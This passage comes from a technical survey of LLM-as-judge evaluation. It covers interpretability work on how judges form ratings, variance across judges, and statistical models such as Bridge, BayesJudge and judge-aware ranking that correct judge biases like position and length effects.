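S_1 and S_2 are the sending part's outputs for the two texts, and ∇R measures how strongly the rating responds to a small change at the receiving part. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, taking a run on one text and setting only the 200 or fewer most important connections to their values from the other text was enough to recover nearly all of the difference in rating. For comparison, Gemma 3 12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections on the grammar task.

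Feldhus and colleagues repeated the tracing but had the models answer with a label, such as "yes" or "no", instead of a number. Some parts of the network mattered in both formats. The researchers call these parts the Latent Evaluator and found them in all three model families, mostly in the middle and late layers. A model processes text through a stack of layers, 62 of them in the larger Gemma. Other parts, usually closer to the output, mattered in only one format and appear to turn the judgment into a number or a word.

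Disabling the shared connections made the models' ratings collapse. To check whether the shared parts do anything besides judging, Feldhus and colleagues set their outputs to zero and gave the models factual questions. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on clinical knowledge fell from 78 to 48 percent, but disabling an equally large random set of parts lowered it to 20 percent. The random set also lowered accuracy more on nearly every test in four of the five models. The exception was Gemma 3 12B, whose accuracy on the clinical questions fell from 79 to 18 percent with the shared parts disabled and to 56 percent with the random set disabled.

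This evidence for a dedicated judging module has three weaknesses. The loss of 30 points means Qwen's shared parts also matter a good deal for recalling facts. The random sets could include early layers, which any task is likely to need, so they are an easy baseline to beat. The collapse in ratings came from a different intervention, which replaced signals with those from the opposite text instead of setting them to zero.

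Feldhus and colleagues tested more directly whether the assessment is independent of the output format. They copied the shared parts' activations from a run that deserved five stars into a run that should have ended in "no". If those activations carry the judgment, the answer should become "yes". With Qwen2.5 7B, the answer changed on every RewardBench pair and on at least 99 percent of pairs in two other tasks. With the other four models, it changed on only 5 to 41 percent of RewardBench pairs, and three of those four results rest on 26 pairs or fewer. They attribute the failures mostly to the format-specific parts not responding to the copied pattern, but acknowledge that the pattern itself might depend on the format.

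Another of their experiments points towards that second possibility. They took the average difference in activations between high-rated and low-rated sentences in the grammar task and added it, at double strength, to the model's activations while it rated something else. In Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the mean rating for logical consistency from 2.75 to 4.94. In Gemma 3 12B, the model they used to check the effect of random changes, changes of the same size lowered ratings. But in four of the five models, adding an activation direction taken from yes/no prompts did not raise numerical ratings by more than 0.1 points. The judgment signal seems to transfer better between subjects than between answer formats.

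*Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) examines at which layers a rating forms in two 32-layer judges, Themis and Prometheus. Vasava and Jiang inserted one error into a news summary, such as a wrong name or a misspelling, and then restored activations from the correct version piece by piece to see where the rating recovered. Up to about layer 15, the models compared the text and carried the result to the position where the rating would appear. Later layers turned that result into a number. When they translated each layer's activations directly into a prediction, a definite rating emerged only at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus.

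The ordinary Llama 3 model from which Themis was built handles the information in much the same way, though its rating emerges two layers later, so this process did not come entirely from training to judge. Vasava and Jiang kept only summaries whose rating changed when they added the error, so their account covers only the errors that a judge detects. The ordinary model changed its rating on just 39 percent of pairs.

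These experiments are the best support for the second reading of a score, as a report on the model's own assessment. Information about quality reaches the relevant place in the network before any particular number emerges, and changing that information changes the score. The score distribution usually reflects the assessment more fully than the written number does. In data from Feldhus and colleagues, the weighted mean correlated better with human labels than the most likely score did in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. Reading the judgment from a single direction inside the network beat the weighted mean in only two of those combinations, so most of the information in that direction already reaches the probabilities.

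However, the judges in these experiments rated one text at a time and gave the number immediately. The J1 judge in the scores-then-verdict format reads two answers and reasons at length before scoring them. No one has traced how it produces those scores or whether its verdict depends on them.

### Averaging leaves the bias

In J1, averaging 32 scores per answer instead of using one raised the judge's accuracy from 72 percent to only 74.8 percent. If every pair had the same true gap in quality and the judge's errors were independent from run to run, accuracy would have risen above 99 percent. Real pairs vary in difficulty, which explains some of the shortfall. But on many of the pairs it still gets wrong, the judge must favor the worse answer in most runs, and averaging can't remove that error.

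Rerunning one judge also misses the larger source of disagreement, which is the differences between judges. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three judges scored the same outputs on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores for an output had a standard deviation of about 0.05 across ten runs of one judge, compared with between 0.10 and 0.22 across the three judges, depending on the criterion. *CyclicJudge* (2026) likewise found that systematic differences between judges contributed more variance to benchmark scores than random noise did. The noise shrank as the evaluated models became more capable, but the systematic differences did not.

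Some of these differences cancel in a pairwise comparison, such as one judge giving higher scores on average than another. In *MÖVE*, Mistral Large 3 gave an average faithfulness score of 0.898, while GPT-4o mini gave 0.823. *CyclicJudge* assigns judges in rotation so that their average offsets cancel, at the same cost per item as using one judge. Rotation doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for longer answers.

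## Inferring quality from judge outputs with a separate statistical model

In the scores-then-verdict format, the judge turns its scores into a verdict without a specified rule. The alternative is to collect the judge's scores, verdicts or explanations from many runs and estimate quality from them with a separate statistical model. The model's assumptions are explicit equations, which researchers can check against new data.

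A separate model can also draw on human ratings and on the judge's record on other pairs.

### Bridge: correcting a judge with a few human labels

Maia Polo and colleagues call their model Bridge. It assumes that people's ratings of an answer depend on a latent score, Z_h, and that the LLM judge's ratings depend on a distorted version of it:

Z_l = βZ_h + γ·X

β is how strongly the judge responds to what people value. X is a list of measurable features, such as length or the amount of bold text, and γ holds the weight of each. A negative weight on length means that the judge rates long answers lower than people would.

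Cutoffs on the latent scale turn a score into a rating. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the probability that a person gives rating k is

P(rating = k) = σ(α_(k+1) − Z_h) − σ(α_k − Z_h)

where α_k and α_(k+1) are the cutoffs below and above that rating. The judge has its own cutoffs. In a pairwise comparison, the three possible ratings are a win for A, a tie and a win for B, and Z_h measures how much people prefer B. If the cutoffs are −1 and 1 and Z_h is 0.5, people choose A 18 percent of the time, call a tie 44 percent of the time and choose B 38 percent of the time.

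Nobody observes Z_h, so Maia Polo and colleagues estimate it in three steps:

1. They find the probability that the judge gives each rating. If the judge writes no reasoning, they read it from the model. Otherwise they sample 50 judgments and count the ratings.
2. They look for the values of Z_l, and one set of cutoffs for the judge, that best reproduce those probabilities.
3. They rearrange the first equation to Z_h = (Z_l − γ·X)/β and choose the β, γ and human cutoffs that make the observed human ratings most likely.

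The last step is a small regression, so it can work with few labels. Maia Polo and colleagues fitted it to between 20 and 320 human labels for six judges, leaving out the features. They used rubric scores for single answers from BigGen Bench and pairwise votes from Chatbot Arena. On both datasets, the corrected judgments were more accurate on average than the raw ones, and their probabilities were closer to how often people gave each rating. Bridge did at least as well as an ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities, but it was clearly better only on the rubric scores.

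Without features, Bridge can only rescale the judge's assessments and move the cutoffs. This can correct a judge that declares too few ties, but two pairs the judge assessed identically still get the same estimate. Features can separate such pairs, but the equation for Z_l has no error term, so Bridge can't account for a mistake that people notice if the judge overlooks it and no feature records it.

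The features are more useful for showing how judges differ from people. On both datasets, all six judges rated long answers lower than people did, although LLM judges have a reputation for favoring length. On Chatbot Arena, they also gave less credit than people did for creative, engaging answers and more for bold text. These are associations, since nobody varied an answer's length while keeping the rest fixed.

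If Bridge's assumptions about a judge are wrong, its estimates of latent quality can be poor even when it predicts ratings well. Maia Polo and colleagues simulated judges whose distortion followed a curve instead of the straight line that Bridge assumes. When the curve was strong, the estimated feature weights remained accurate and the predicted rating probabilities were off by 0.08 on average, but the latent human scores were off by 0.56, on a scale where their standard deviation was 1.

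*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) makes a similar adjustment to rank new models. It combines human and LLM comparisons of older models to estimate how each LLM judge's verdicts differ from people's, given features such as length and formatting. Only LLM judges then need to compare a new model with the older ones.

### A regression on the judge's explanation and score

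A judge's explanation may contain information that its score leaves out. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, convert the explanation into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text, and fit a small regression to the embedding and the score together. For pairs, one version starts from two pointwise scores, b_1 and b_2, and their explanations, e_1 and e_2:

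P(first answer preferred) = σ(θ·[φ(e_1) − φ(e_2)] + w·log(b_1/b_2) + c)

Here φ is the embedding, and the regression learns θ, w and c from labeled pairs. If θ and c are 0 and w is 1, scores of 4 and 2 give the first answer a 67 percent chance of being preferred. The regression could learn, for example, that an explanation mentioning a factual error should count for more than the score suggests. Another version uses the single explanation and the verdict probability from a judge that compares both answers in one run.

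Sahoo and colleagues tested both versions on two sets of answer pairs. Pairs in Offset Bias contain a good answer and a fluent one with a serious error, while those in Nectar are more ordinary. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Offset Bias, Prometheus 2 7B | Offset Bias, Llama 3.1 8B | Nectar, Prometheus 2 7B | Nectar, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scores | 64.8 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
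| Direct verdict | 53.5 | 53.1 | 70.7 | 71.0 |
| Regression on one explanation and the verdict | 60.5 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 69.4 |
| Regression on two explanations and scores | 78.3 | 80.0 | 71.1 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 78.8 | 72.3 | 75.1 | 77.0 |

On Offset Bias, 680 labeled pairs were enough to raise Llama 3.1 8B to 80.0 percent, about the same as the pointwise scores of Llama 3.1 70B. On Nectar, the regressions used 8,390 pairs and gained almost nothing, and three of the four results were below the judge's direct verdict. In principle, a regression can match the judge it starts from by ignoring the embedding, but the weights it learns can still do worse on new pairs.

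GPT-4 ranked the answers in Nectar, and the errors in Offset Bias are deliberate, so the labels on these pairs did not come from people. A regression trained on Offset Bias may learn how explanations describe deliberate errors, in which case the gain would not carry over to other pairs.

Sahoo and colleagues used human ratings for single answers. For Prometheus's scores of summaries, a regression cut the mean squared error from 6.35 to 2.63, but the rank correlation with human scores fell from 0.32 to 0.29. On a second dataset, the rank correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.24. A correction can bring scores much closer to human ratings without making them more useful for choosing between two answers.

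### BayesJudge: fallible raters and position bias

Bridge takes the human ratings as its standard. *BayesJudge* treats people as fallible too, and models every label as a noisy observation of a latent verdict, which can be a win for A, a tie or a win for B. Each pair has a preference θ and a tendency to tie τ, and the three verdicts have probabilities proportional to

e^θ, e^τ and e^(−θ)

Each human rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how often that rater gives each label for each latent verdict. A rater who calls 30 percent of true ties a win for A has 0.3 in that cell. An LLM judge instead has a position-bias term β, which is positive if the judge favors the first answer. The log-odds that the judge chooses A over B are

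2θ + 2β with A first, and 2θ − 2β with A second

Suppose the log-odds of choosing A are 2.0 in one order and −0.4 in the other. Leaving out ties, the judge then chooses A 88 percent of the time in the first order and 40 percent in the second. This gives θ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, and without position bias the judge would choose A 69 percent of the time. We could not separate θ from β using only one order. Since a written verdict doesn't include its log-odds, BayesJudge estimates the bias from many pairs shown in both orders.

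Raters also need the option to declare a tie. If they are forced to choose and split 60 to 40 for A, we can't tell whether every pair had a real winner or 90 percent were ties that raters also broke 60 to 40.

On simulated data, BayesJudge distinguished a biased judge from an unbiased one. On real summaries, the researchers withheld each human rater's labels in turn and predicted them from the remaining evidence. The table shows the percentage of labels predicted correctly for three experts and five crowdworkers.

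| Evidence | Experts | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's labels | 43.7 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4o mini's verdicts | 59.5 | 39.2 |
| Both | 65.3 | 42.3 |

Adding the LLM judge's verdicts to the human labels improved predictions for experts by 22 points but worsened them for crowdworkers by 27. The two groups apparently had different ideas of a good summary, so no single latent verdict could fit both. The model's uncertainty was more broadly useful. It had a correlation of 0.40 with how much the human raters disagreed, so it could help pick out pairs that need more review.

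### Giving judges different reliabilities

When several judges vote, a simple count gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a reliability r_k for each judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(judge k prefers model i to model j) = σ(r_k(s_i − s_j))

Here s is the latent quality of a whole model instead of that of a single answer. In one experiment, the judges' estimated reliabilities ranged from 3.51 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo to 0.05 for a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. If one model's s is 0.5 higher than another's, Kimi picks the better model 85 percent of the time and the Llama version picks it 51 percent of the time.

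The method needs no human labels. With ten judges and Chatbot Arena conversations, its ranking of 20 models had a correlation of 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 when all judges counted equally. GPT-4 moved from third place to first, which fits its reputation at the time, but it led the next model by only 0.003 and the confidence intervals were about 0.4 wide.

In another test, with six weak judges and two strong ones, the weighting raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. That reference came from the same weighted method applied to all the data, so the test favored it. The simulations are more convincing. In them, when judges differed in reliability and the model ignored it, extra data made the 95 percent confidence intervals contain the true value less often, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values.

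*AGORA* applies the same idea to ratings, again without human labels. It gives roughly four times the weight to a judge whose ratings change twice as much for the same difference in quality.

Without outside labels, reliability can only mean agreement with the ranking the judges jointly produce. If nine of ten judges prefer long answers, the tenth will look unreliable. Xu and colleagues therefore warn against reading r_k as a measure of objective correctness.

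### From verdicts back to scores

A statistical model can also infer scores from a judge's outputs when the judge gives no scores. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) had judges compare two essays, name the better one overall and then list the qualities in which it was better. A second language model grouped differently worded qualities into shared features, such as vocabulary or organization.

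Each essay has a latent score for every feature, and the sum of its leads determines its chance of winning:

P(first essay wins) = σ(Δ_1 + … + Δ_K + β)

Δ_k is the first essay's lead on feature k, and β is again position bias. A second equation covers the reasons:

P(judge cites feature k) = σ(winner's lead on k + m_k)

where m_k is the judge's general readiness to mention that feature. Suppose the first essay leads by 0.8 on grammar and 0.5 on organization but trails by 0.3 on vocabulary. Its total lead is 1.0, so without position bias it wins 73 percent of the time. One verdict reveals little about the separate leads, but each essay took part in 40 comparisons. An essay that often wins with praise for its grammar ends up with a high grammar score.

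Arnaudo and colleagues tried this with four judges on two sets of 100 student essays. The rank correlation between the total scores and human scores was 0.89 to 0.92 for essays by English learners and 0.77 to 0.86 for persuasive essays. One judge's position bias was as large as 2.6, enough that it would choose the essay in its favored position 93 percent of the time when two essays were equally good.

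The breakdown by feature is less certain than the total. On comparisons left out of the fitting, the model predicted verdicts with 72 to 85 percent less squared error than guessing. Its predictions of which features a judge would cite were only 3 to 23 percent better than assuming the judge cites each feature at its average rate. The judges also wrote their reasons after the verdict, so some may have justified a choice already made.

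### Combining a score gap with a verdict

A developer with both scores and a verdict can combine them by Bayes' rule. If A and B are equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds that A is better after a score gap g and a verdict y are

P(g | A better)/P(g | B better) × P(y | g, A better)/P(y | g, B better)

The second fraction depends on g because the scores may already predict the verdict.

Suppose one of two answers, A and B, is better by half a point, and the gap between their scores has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The better answer then gets the higher score 69 percent of the time. The judge gives A one point more than B. This gap is e^(2 × 0.5 × 1) = 2.72 times as likely if A is better than if B is, so the probability that A is better rises from 50 to 73 percent. The judge then writes a verdict for A, and its verdicts are also right 69 percent of the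 time.

**If the verdict is independent evidence,** the second fraction doesn't depend on the score gap. It is 0.69/0.31, or 2.24 when calculated from the unrounded probabilities. The odds that A is better become 2.72 × 2.24 = 6.1, which is a probability of 86 percent.

**If the judge almost always chooses the higher-scored answer,** then when A scores higher, it might choose A 98 percent of the time if A is better and 96 percent of the time if B is better. The second fraction is then 0.98/0.96 = 1.02, so the odds become 2.78 and the probability that A is better is 73.5 percent.

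The verdict is equally accurate in both cases but adds less than half a percentage point in the second. A developer who assumed independence would report 86 percent confidence on pairs where A is better only 73.5 percent of the time. If people reviewed only pairs with reported confidence below 80 percent, they would miss these.

The scores-then-verdict format is probably closer to the second case, because the judge's scores are already in its context when it produces the verdict. To estimate the second fraction, a researcher needs to take labeled pairs with similar score gaps and count how often the verdict follows the scores when they are right and when they are wrong.

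### When judges share their errors

The same problem affects panels of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of k judges is worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli counted a judgment as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 9/4.13 = 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. A test on pairs from RewardBench gave 2.0.

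When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0 percent, and its best member alone reached 71.8 percent. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or fitting a confusion matrix for each, closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent votes would have achieved.

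Repeated votes from one model are worth even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 among votes from the same Qwen3 judge. By Kohli's formula, any number of such votes is worth at most 1.06 independent ones.

Most of the models in this section assume that judges' errors are independent once quality, reliability and any modeled bias are known. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead includes hidden influences that several judges share, such as a preference for long answers. It separates them from quality by analyzing how the judges' scores vary together, which reduced error by up to 26.8 percent across 12 benchmarks. But correlations alone aren't enough to identify which hidden influence is quality. Zhao and colleagues usually assume that it is the strongest one, so if the strongest is a shared bias, the method will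 treat that bias as quality.

The biases Maia Polo and colleagues found are of this kind, since length shifted all six judges away from human judgments in the same direction. A small set of human ratings can help identify the right influence, as Zhao and colleagues suggest. The ratings have to come from people whose judgment the developer wants to match, because the experts and crowdworkers in BayesJudge's data would have led to different answers.
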